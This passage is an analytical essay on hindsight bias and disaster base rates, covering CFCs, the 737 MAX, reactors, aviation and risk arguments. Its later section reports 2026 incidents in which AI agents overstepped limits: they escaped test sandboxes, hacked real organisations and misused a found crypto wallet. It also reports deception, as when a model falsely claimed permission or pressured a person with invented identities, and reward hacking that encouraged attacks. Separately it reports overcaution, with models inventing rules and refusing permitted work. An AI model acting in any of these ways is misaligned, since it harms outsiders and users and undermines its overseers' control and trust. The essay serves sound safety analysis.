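1. Choose a decision, a decision-maker and a date before the disaster.
2. Collect only documents that existed by that date and that the decision-maker could have seen.
3. Collect the same kinds of documents from similar projects that went well, and count the similar warnings in them.
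4. Give both sets, without names, to specialists who don't know which project ended in disaster.

Inquiries usually skip the third step. As Baron and Hershey note, nobody sets up a commission of inquiry into a decision that turned out well. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which Fischhoff credits in *Hindsight bias* as a strong influence on his work, showed that the signs of the coming attack had been buried among many that meant nothing.

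Suppose a certain kind of warning precedes nine out of ten disasters but also appears in three out of ten projects that go well. Seeing the warning then roughly triples the estimated risk of disaster, for example from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. A manager who stopped work at every such warning would almost always stop a safe project.

Nobody seems to have counted the warnings in projects comparable to CFCs or the 737 MAX, so the test can only be rough.

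### CFCs in 1928

When Midgley and Kettering decided on CFCs in 1928, their gas had passed its safety tests. There was no theory of the ozone layer yet, so they could not have found a warning about ozone.

In 1928, a suspicious chemist could have written at most that the gas was extremely stable and would therefore build up in the air. The same was true of argon, which lamp makers were already putting in light bulbs and which does no harm. A rule that would have stopped CFCs on those grounds would also have stopped argon, so the third step clears Midgley as well, and he looks careless only to someone who knows about the ozone hole.

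How harshly to judge the manufacturers depends on the date. DuPont could read Molina and Rowland's paper by the end of 1974. But by 1984 the US National Academy of Sciences had cut its forecast of ozone loss so much that waiting looked more reasonable than it does now, knowing what Farman's team reported in 1985.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

The test gives a different result for the 737 MAX. The decision was whether to let the airplane keep flying, and December 2018 is a suitable date for judging it. By then the FAA knew that a false sensor reading had triggered MCAS on two flights, one of which had crashed, and its staff had made their estimate of about 15 more fatal crashes. Boeing also had its test pilot's slow reaction on record. A strict test has to leave out some familiar facts, such as a third pilot's having saved the earlier flight, which Bloomberg reported only after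 the second crash.

Some of this evidence looks weaker when compared with projects that went well. The FAA issues hundreds of directives a year about unsafe conditions in aircraft and usually lets the aircraft fly until they are repaired, which hardly ever leads to a crash. Even the estimate of 15 crashes meant only about one crash in 19 million flights, if each airplane made 2,000 flights a year. The previous generation of 737s had roughly one fatal crash from all causes in 10 to 20 million flights. The FAA was therefore accepting that one fault might nearly double the risk, but not that another crash was imminent.

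Other evidence was strong even without hindsight. New airliners rarely crash in their second year of service because of their own flight controls. When flight 610 crashed, the MAX fleet had flown fewer than 200 airplane-years. At the FAA's estimated rate of one crash in 9,600 airplane-years, the chance of a crash that early was at most about 2 percent. This should have made FAA staff doubt the estimate, although they could have replied that pilots had since received instructions they lacked when flight 610 crashed. The FAA had also acted on less before. In January 2013 it grounded Boeing's 787 nine days after the first of two battery failures, neither of which killed anyone.

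The documents therefore support the criticism that Boeing and the FAA knew of a specific and serious danger, but not the stronger claim that a second crash within months was obvious. The case against Boeing's engineers in 2015 and 2016 is harder to judge, because nobody has counted how many similar questions they raised about features that never caused trouble. However, Boeing could have seen that MCAS was unacceptable without predicting a crash, because the certification rules already required that no single fault be able to cause a catastrophe.

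### How hindsight affects both sides of the argument

Correcting for hindsight weakens Pinker's suggestion that disasters like Chernobyl result from bungling. Some decisions that look stupid now were ordinary decisions with terrible results, and the people who made them were more competent than their reputations suggest. This makes the disasters that followed better examples of catastrophes caused by competent people.

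The same correction also weakens Kroll and colleagues' claim that the risks were well known beforehand. Knowing about a disaster makes it look avoidable, so "nobody could have known" sounds like an excuse even when it is true, as it was for CFCs in 1928. It may also be partly true of the fallout from Castle Bravo, whose planners relied on a reasonable theory.

Good outcomes distort judgement too. In one of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students read about a classmate who bet on cards for both of them. They were more willing to let the classmate keep choosing after a win than after a loss, even when the losing classmate had chosen more sensibly. NASA's run of successful flights before Challenger and the Deepwater Horizon crew's safety record made both look more competent than the evidence justified. Some organisations that still have a good reputation may owe part of it to luck.

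## How often do competent institutions cause catastrophe?

Luck can explain one organisation's good safety record, but it matters much less across thousands of years of reactor operation or millions of flights. Totals like these are needed to calculate base rates, which a list of disasters leaves out.

### Nuclear reactors

Engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident by probabilistic risk assessment. They list the sequences of failures that could damage the core, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the figures. In 1966 General Electric estimated that each of three main subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years, and multiplied these rates to put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per reactor per year. That multiplication is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, notes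 that the tsunami at Fukushima disabled all but one of the 13 backup diesel generators at once.

By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had run for a combined 15,247 years. Raju counts eight accidents in which a significant amount of fuel melted: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three at Fukushima, and three lesser-known cases in France and East Germany. That is about one per 1,900 years of operation. The makers of three newer designs had predicted rates for their reactors of between one per 1.4 million years and one per 10 million years.

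The comparison is a little unfair, because the makers were describing new reactors and the accidents happened in old ones. Raju allowed for steady improvements in safety and still could not reconcile the makers' estimates with the accident record. Estimates for existing plants are a fairer test. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission report, gives a median of about one core-damage accident in 20,000 reactor-years for American plants. The United States had had one such accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. At the estimated rate, the chance of at least one in that time is about 17 percent, so the American record alone does not refute the American estimates. But if reactors everywhere had been as safe as the median American plant, the chance of as many accidents as the world has had would be about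 1 in 7,000, even counting Fukushima as a single accident.

Siu and colleagues object to pooling the world's reactors because doing so treats a Soviet plant and an American one as identical and ignores what engineers changed after each accident. The years since Fukushima support them somewhat. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, counts 415 reactors in operation, which implies roughly 6,000 reactor-years since March 2011, apparently without another core melting. If the old rate still applied, the chance of going that long without one would be between 4 and 9 percent.

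They also report that early assessments, which relied on expert judgement, overestimated how often the initial faults occur. If the totals were still too low, the analysts probably misjudged how faults combine, or left some out.

Most core melts are not catastrophes. Three Mile Island released about a two-millionth as much radioactive iodine as Chernobyl. Siu and colleagues count Chernobyl as the only accident with a large release before people nearby could evacuate, or one in about 15,200 reactor-years. At that rate, 415 reactors would have one such accident every 37 years. But a rate based on a single event is very uncertain, and their 90 percent range runs from about one every 12 years to one every 800.

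### More flights, fewer crashes

The harm to expect from an activity over some period is

H = r × N × s

where r is the rate of accidents per occasion, N the exposure, or number of occasions, and s the severity, or average harm per accident. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) shows how the first two combine. Between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, the rate of fatal accidents fell by 60 percent while the number of flights rose by 22 percent. Fatal accidents therefore fell to 0.40 × 1.22, or 49 percent, of their earlier number. With traffic growing that fast, the rate has to fall by 18 percent a decade just to keep the number of crashes constant.

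The number of deaths is much less steady than the number of fatal accidents. Boeing counted 31 fatal accidents in the past decade, with 1,115 deaths on board. It left out the Air India 787 crash of June 2025 because its rules exclude accidents whose cause is undetermined. That crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). Including it would raise the number of fatal accidents by 3 percent and the deaths on board by 22 percent.

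The number of fatal accidents also depends on how they are defined. For 2025, Boeing lists three and the airline trade body IATA (2026) lists eight. The International Civil Aviation Organization lists four, as quoted in Human Progress' *Global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025*. All three counts are tiny compared with the nearly 40 million flights airlines operate each year. IATA puts the rate for 2021–2025 at one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. Boeing's figures for the jet age, since 1959, come to about one per 1.5 million.

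The airline data are also consistent with more competent organisations having fewer accidents at the same work. Airlines must pass a safety audit to join IATA, and over those five years its members had 0.80 accidents of all kinds per million flights, compared with 1.27 for the whole industry. Members also tend to be larger and richer, so the audit may not explain the difference.

A competent industry can still produce an airplane that is less safe than its predecessor. By Boeing's count, the 737 MAX has had 0.27 fatal crashes that destroyed the airplane per million flights, compared with 0.08 for the previous generation of 737s.

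### Medicines and released species

In 2002 Karen Lasser and colleagues reported that 16 of the 548 new drugs approved in the United States between 1975 and 1999, or 2.9 percent, had been withdrawn for safety reasons. The 16 do not include Vioxx, which was approved in 1999, because Merck did not withdraw it until 2004. In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues found only three withdrawals among 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, although about a third had needed a new safety warning or similar action. It is hard to say whether drugs became safer, because the two studies followed them for different lengths of time and regulators may now prefer a warning to a withdrawal.

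Biologists who release insects to control weeds have a better record than the cane toad case suggests. Max Suckling and René Sforza reviewed 512 such species in 2014 and found that more than 99 percent had caused no known significant harm to other plants. The exceptions include the moth *Cactoblastis*, which cleared prickly pear from Australian farmland but attacks native cacti in North America. Some harm may have been missed, because often nobody looked for it. The figure also doesn't apply to animals like the cane toad, since specialists choose weed-eating insects for their narrow diets.

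Neither percentage measures severity. A drug withdrawn after a handful of injuries counts the same as one that injured thousands.

### Where feedback is fast

Of these fields, aviation has improved most clearly and gets the fastest feedback. Flight Safety Foundation counted about 110 airliner accidents a year from 2020 to 2024, about 12 of them fatal. Airliner crashes are obvious, and investigators usually recover the flight recorders. Reactor engineers have had a core melt to study only every few years, and the damage from a released insect can take decades to appear. Banking crises are frequent, but their lessons are ambiguous and slow to emerge. Luc Laeven and Fabián Valencia of the International Monetary Fund counted 151 systemic banking crises between 1970 and 2017, with no steady decline.

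Feedback is only part of the explanation, because institutions also differ in how much they lose when they cause harm. When a plane crashes, the airline loses the plane, passengers and customers, whereas the makers of leaded gasoline lost almost nothing when their product harmed children.

### When the calculated risk is tiny

Experts who have no record to count must calculate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is only correct if the argument behind it is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound, then

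P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. A safety report estimates only P(X | A). Suppose it gives one in a billion, the chance of a flaw in the argument is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999 + 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−6</sup>

The real risk is about a thousand times the reported risk of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the reported figure more precise would barely change the real risk.

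One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess at how often scientific papers are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Their main case is a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of containing one.

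The safety case relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions without destroying the Earth or the Moon. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The experts had missed this mistake, but correcting it lowered the estimated risk to below one in a trillion per year.

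That result shows that the weakest number in the worked example is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has much idea what this chance is in the collider case. If most flaws are harmless, the example's figure of one in a thousand could be far too high.

Westinghouse predicted about one core-damage accident in 2 million reactor-years for its AP1000 design. Past reactors have had roughly one in 1,900 reactor-years. If there is a 10 percent chance that Westinghouse's analysis missed something important, and that the AP1000 is therefore only as safe as past reactors, the overall risk is about one accident in 19,000 reactor-years, a hundred times the company's figure.

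Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to do so. They also apply the argument to themselves. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10 percent chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in 10 million. Their paper does seem to contain a mistake, since it attributes Castle Bravo's surprising yield to lithium-7, an explanation that later work by Bates and Chadwick makes doubtful.

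The best remedy is to find independent arguments for the same conclusion. A 2008 study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would not endanger the Earth. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep their electric charge, and that if dangerous ones could exist, cosmic rays would already have created some and destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail before the Earth was in danger. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. A calculation might give such a figure if every assumption is right, but nobody can be that sure of the assumptions.

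### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, starting a reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Berkeley discussions, travelled to Michigan to consult the physicist Arthur Compton (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Hans Bethe, who would head the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low. In a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus, he said he "didn't believe it from the first minute".

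The reaction can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller calculated a safety factor, the energy lost divided by the energy produced. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three deliberately assumed a rate that was probably much too high. The factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature. Its lowest value was about 1.6, as quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, and only bombs far larger than any then planned could heat the air enough to reach it.

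The Manhattan Project scientists were right that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. They had two separate reasons for confidence: the reaction would lose too much energy to sustain itself, and the bomb could produce only limited heat. But they did not write up the calculation until 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, and their report ended by calling for more work because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rate and found it lower than the report had assumed.

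The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Compton would have refused to go ahead with the atomic bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth exceeded about three in a million. Under Ord and colleagues' formula, the risk calculation could show that this limit was met only if the chance of a disastrous error in the calculation was also below three in a million, and nobody seems to have estimated that chance.

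### The Asilomar pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of experiment. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

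About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research with precautions matched to the estimated danger, and not to do some experiments. They wanted sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Roy Curtiss and his colleagues at the University of Alabama soon bred a strain that needed nutrients it would rarely find outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated.

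Nobody has traced a disease outbreak to this research. That is good evidence that ordinary gene splicing is safe, but weak evidence that the pause prevented anything, because the feared organisms may never have been dangerous. The pause was also fairly easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on government grants, and the delay lasted only months. The organisers kept biological weapons, a harder problem on which agreement was less likely, off the agenda.

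### Risks without a record

Accident rates from established fields can mislead about new ones, because they come after a long period of learning. Boeing reports 5.65 airplanes lost per million flights for jet models now out of service, including the earliest, and 0.16 for the 737 generation before the MAX. Engineers learned how to make much of that improvement from crashes, so the early rate is the better guide for a new technology.

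A few occasions without a disaster show little about how likely one is, just as small drug trials can miss rare injuries. Even a long record without a disaster can mislead if the disaster would kill everyone because, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out, people can only observe a record in which it hasn't happened.

The rates can still improve a forecast. Most flights, drugs and released insects do no serious harm, which is evidence that experts are not usually careless. The rates also give reason to doubt a one-in-a-million risk estimate from the people who built a machine, at least until someone has tested the estimate against events or independent arguments.

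*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the risk from AI with the Challenger launch. It considers the objection that the engineers who warned against the launch had objective probabilities, while people forecasting AI do not. It replies that the engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that decisions about risk usually depend on rough expert judgement. That is true, but the engineers had 24 earlier flights to learn from, and this difference of degree matters.

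## What have accidents with AI systems shown so far?

NASA's engineers had 24 shuttle flights to learn from before Challenger. By late 2026, AI developers could learn from laboratory studies of how AI models fail and from a series of real accidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task step by step, for example by running programs or using websites, instead of only answering questions. None of the accidents was a catastrophe, but they are direct evidence on whether harmful mistakes disappear as AI models become more capable.

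### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An AI model can fail by steadily pursuing the wrong aim or by behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error comes from erratic behaviour. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ across repeated attempts at the same task. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all of its error is inconsistent.

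The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI would behave in situations that matter for safety. The models usually attempted each question at least 30 times.

The longer the models reasoned, the more of their error came from inconsistency. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much less consistent. As Qwen3 models got larger, they made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors also became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest was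 noisy.

Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour and will be less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If they are right, the main danger is the kind of accidental harm that Pinker called self-refuting.

The evidence for such a broad forecast is thin. The models date from 2025, and the inconsistent share of a model's error can rise while both kinds of error fall. For example, a small model with a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 has an error of 0.40, of which 25 percent is inconsistent. A larger model with a bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.06 has an error of only 0.10, but 60 percent of it is inconsistent.

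On a single pass-or-fail test, the inconsistent share of a model's error must rise as the model improves. If a model fails a fraction p of the time, its error is p, its bias² is p² and its variance is p(1 − p), so the inconsistent share is 1 − p. That share is 20 percent for a model that fails 80 percent of the time, and 90 percent for one that fails 10 percent of the time. Rare failures therefore count as mostly inconsistent, even if they come from a wrong aim that only occasionally affects the model's behaviour. Hägele and colleagues scored the software repairs this way, averaged over many tests.

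Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge a limit in their tasks, which had clear right answers, and they think the models' training had rewarded roughly the right things. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing by mistake, consistent error will dominate as models improve. Inconsistent errors are also easier to reduce, because averaging E attempts divides the variance by E. Averaging works for exam questions but seldom for an agent acting in the world, which often cannot undo its actions.

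### Safer models on riskier work

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged the model to be the best-aligned it had released, meaning that it came closest to behaving as its developers intended. But Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", because the model was much more capable, worked with less supervision and was better at getting around restrictions.

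Anthropic's system card for the model, a report on its abilities and behaviour, compares it to a mountain guide. An expert guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients hire experts for harder climbs and experts can get them to more dangerous places. This can happen even if the guide stays careful, unlike in theories of risk compensation, where drivers become careless.

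*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card, reports that Mythos Preview took destructive actions 18 to 25 percent of the time in coding tests that started each model partway through a session, compared with 40 to 48 percent for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. In another test, Mythos Preview's failure rate was 0.8 percent, compared with 25 percent for the older Opus 4.5.

Mythos Preview took destructive actions about half as often as Opus 4.6, but it would do as much harm in total if people gave it twice as many opportunities to take them, or if each accident caused twice as much damage.

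The risk report also excludes "honest mistakes" by the model, the kind of failure that caused many human disasters, as well as deliberate misuse by people. It covers harmful actions that conflict with the principles Anthropic trains its models to follow, or that are plainly undesirable, whether or not the model means to raise the risk. The "very low" risk estimate therefore does not cover an AI that recommends a dangerous drug after sincerely misreading the evidence. Anthropic also reported errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It considered them minor for this model but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

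In March, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk report on Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misbehaviour was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. That record was less reassuring than it seemed, because an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside computers during a test in January, and Anthropic did not find out until August.

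### The incidents of 2026

Developers measure how well their models can hack by asking them to break into practice networks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left such a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

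Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the computers were connected to the real internet. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. A later model, Mythos 5, published malware in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation.

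These incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. As in other cases, a low rate still produced accidents because there were so many runs. The search had also missed some records, including those of the January break-in. A second search, of about 481 million records, found no other cases as serious.

Other developers had similar accidents. The table draws mainly on the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Several incidents became public months after they happened.

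| Developer | What its agents did | When | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Broke into three companies during a test | May | 18 September |
| OpenAI | Got into an Australian government portal for health statistics | 18 June | 24 September |
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | 8–13 July | July |
| Anthropic | Sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder | 18 July | 9 October |
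| Meta | Broke into another company during a test | Not stated | August |

Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that by late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them. The damage was small compared with the disasters in earlier sections. Philadelphia's police website marked the false tip as spam, and the Australian government said that no personal information had been accessed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the false tip and similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact". Like Sagan's false alarms, these incidents are better evidence that safeguards fail than of how much harm would result.

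### What the agents were trying to do

METR concluded that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that scored their test worked. It also found that 7 percent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so any account of the agents' motives that relies on their records should be treated with some caution.

Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own. In July it attributed the incidents mostly to the faulty test setup, because the models had treated real targets as part of the exercise. In September it withdrew part of that explanation. It now thought the models had shown two faults: interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and pressing on with a task even when that might do harm.

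Mythos 5 is the clearest example. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' date was in 2026. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to judge that the internet was real when Anthropic showed them the same evidence piece by piece. When researchers replayed the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but generally continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

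Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic asked whether it had permission, the model answered yes in 75 percent of samples. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission, the model admitted every time that nobody had.

In human terms, Opus 4.7 failed to examine a risk it would have discovered by asking one question. Mythos 5 is harder to classify, for the same reason that the Model Penal Code is hard to apply to people who talk themselves into a convenient belief. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

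The faulty setup does not explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software. Anthropic reviewed the case and found that telling the model it was dealing with real people did little to stop it.

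OpenAI's agents also found justifications for overriding objections. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian article based on reporting by Fortune, describes a model that found somebody's cryptocurrency wallet in June and used it to buy something it needed for its task. In its notes, the model considered whether it had permission, then reasoned that the money was probably abandoned and that somebody might steal it anyway.

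The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested that OpenAI's training accidentally rewarded such behaviour. If a scoring program doesn't detect cheating, the model gets full marks and becomes more likely to cheat again. Anthropic found some experimental support for this when it trained a version of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in scoring and put it in a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face incident. That version carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models in the comparison ever did. The experiment shows that such training can lead to attacks, but not that it caused OpenAI's. If Bengio is right, the failures came from rewarding the wrong behaviour, which Hägele and colleagues had left out of their measurements.

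### What the companies got wrong

Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built its faulty tests, had each misunderstood how the other's part of the system worked. Neither checked whether the test computers could reach the internet or watched the tests closely enough to notice when they did. TechSpot quotes Anthropic calling the incidents a "failure of operational security". The records had been available for months, but Anthropic searched them only after OpenAI disclosed its own accident. Google's and Meta's accidents also happened in tests that Irregular ran.

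OpenAI conceded that warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack could have prompted an earlier response. By mid-October, its public list of incidents had grown to 19. Four that it added that month had happened in June, but it did not discover three of them until August or September.

Anthropic also made a decision during training that it now regrets. It had prepared exercises to teach the model to accept failure when a task was legitimately impossible, but its researchers weren't sure the exercises worked and suspected that they made the model lazy. They trained one version of Mythos 5 with the exercises and one without. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Its safety scores were slightly worse, but within the range of normal variation. Later experiments suggested that the exercises reduced biased reasoning and were not a major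 cause of laziness.

Pinker expected that engineers would test a powerful AI before giving it control of anything. These companies did test their models, and many of the accidents happened during the tests. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The company learned how Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 behaved in that situation only after it had put both into use.

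### Do newer models cause less harm?

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations to compare its models. One was a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. The company counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Another set of tasks, unrelated to hacking, measured how often a model tried to escape its restricted environment. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

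| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the restricted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the restricted environment mostly became rarer in newer models, but severely harmful actions did not fall steadily. Mythos 5 was far worse than the less capable models before it, while the even more capable Mythos 5.1 was much better. So greater ability did not reliably make the models safer or more dangerous. Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that training that rewarded cheating explains much of the difference.

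These rates probably overstate how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often such impossible tasks come up in practice. Whenever the models did something severely harmful, their reasoning correctly treated some part of the situation as fake. But the models in the real incidents had drawn the same conclusion and been wrong.

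Mythos 5 was the most dangerous model in this exercise and also the most consistent, so it doesn't look like a "hot mess" here. It failed 82 percent of the time. If the exercise is treated as a single pass-or-fail test, inconsistency accounts for only 18 percent of its error, compared with 88 percent for Sonnet 5.

One encouraging result from July turned out to be mostly luck. The unreleased research model had stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, and Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that newer models behaved better. But when researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped only about 5 or 6 percent of the time, so its one real run had made it look much safer than it was. Mythos 5.1 stopped about 14 percent of the time in the same situation.

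Since then, Anthropic's models have also made the opposite mistake. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report from late November, reports complaints that Claude leaves tasks unfinished. A company representative suggested that during long tasks the model sometimes invents rules for itself and follows them so strictly that it refuses permitted actions. In tests on open-ended research problems, the newer Mythos 5.2 stopped without running the experiment in 63 percent of medium-difficulty sessions. In programming tests it left achievable work unfinished in 6 to 13 percent of sessions, compared with 4 percent for the earlier Fable 5.1. Changes to the instructions and the software managing the agent reduced the problem. An agent that stops too early does less damage than one that breaks into a company, but users who find it unhelpful press developers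 to make the next model more persistent, as Anthropic's employees did when they preferred the less cautious version of Mythos 5.

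## Which of the causes would persist in superhuman AI?

Claude models have erred both by pressing on too long and by giving up too early, but no model is yet clearly superhuman, so nobody can count the accidents of superhuman AI. A rougher method is to ask what each cause of the human disasters depends on and whether greater ability would change that. Some causes depend on human bodies and careers, while others depend on the physical world or on rivals, which would be much the same whoever was in charge.

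### Tiredness, lapses and scattered knowledge

The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened in the early hours of the morning. Machines need no sleep, so fatigue would disappear even without superhuman ability. Lapses could persist, because they can happen without fatigue. Hägele and colleagues found that models became less consistent the longer they reasoned.

The people who supervise AI will still get tired and bored. Kroll and colleagues describe an Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in 2018. The automated system had failed to recognise her, and the safety driver did not step in. Prosecutors charged the driver. People who only watch an automatic system lose track of what it is doing, which makes them poor backups. An AI that needed no supervisor would remove this weakness, but then no human would be checking it.

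Knowledge gets scattered because people have limited memory, and because departments, rank and secrecy keep them from sharing what they know. Greater ability should help a great deal with this. One system could have read all of Boeing's records and connected MCAS's reliance on a single sensor with the test pilot's slow reaction. But no system can connect facts that nobody recorded, such as the reactivity margin at Chernobyl when the test began. Rival organisations also keep facts from each other. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) notes that AI developers may not share the details of an accident for fear of revealing how their systems work.

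### Overconfidence and tolerated warnings

People become overconfident partly because they estimate their errors from only the sources of error they know about. Training and testing give language models a further reason to be overconfident, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

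In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on this research, the speaker proposes deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a wrong answer costs k points and the model has a probability p of being right. Answering then earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 9, the model should answer only when it is more than 90 percent sure. A model that is 20 percent sure gains 0.2 points on average by guessing under the usual scoring, and loses 7 points under the new one.

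The speaker sees no reason in principle why developers could not train these errors away completely. If so, overconfidence persists because of how developers score models rather than a lack of ability. But graders can penalize errors only on questions whose answers they know. A superhuman system could learn from the history of speed-of-light measurements to widen its error margins, though it still could not list the errors it had overlooked.

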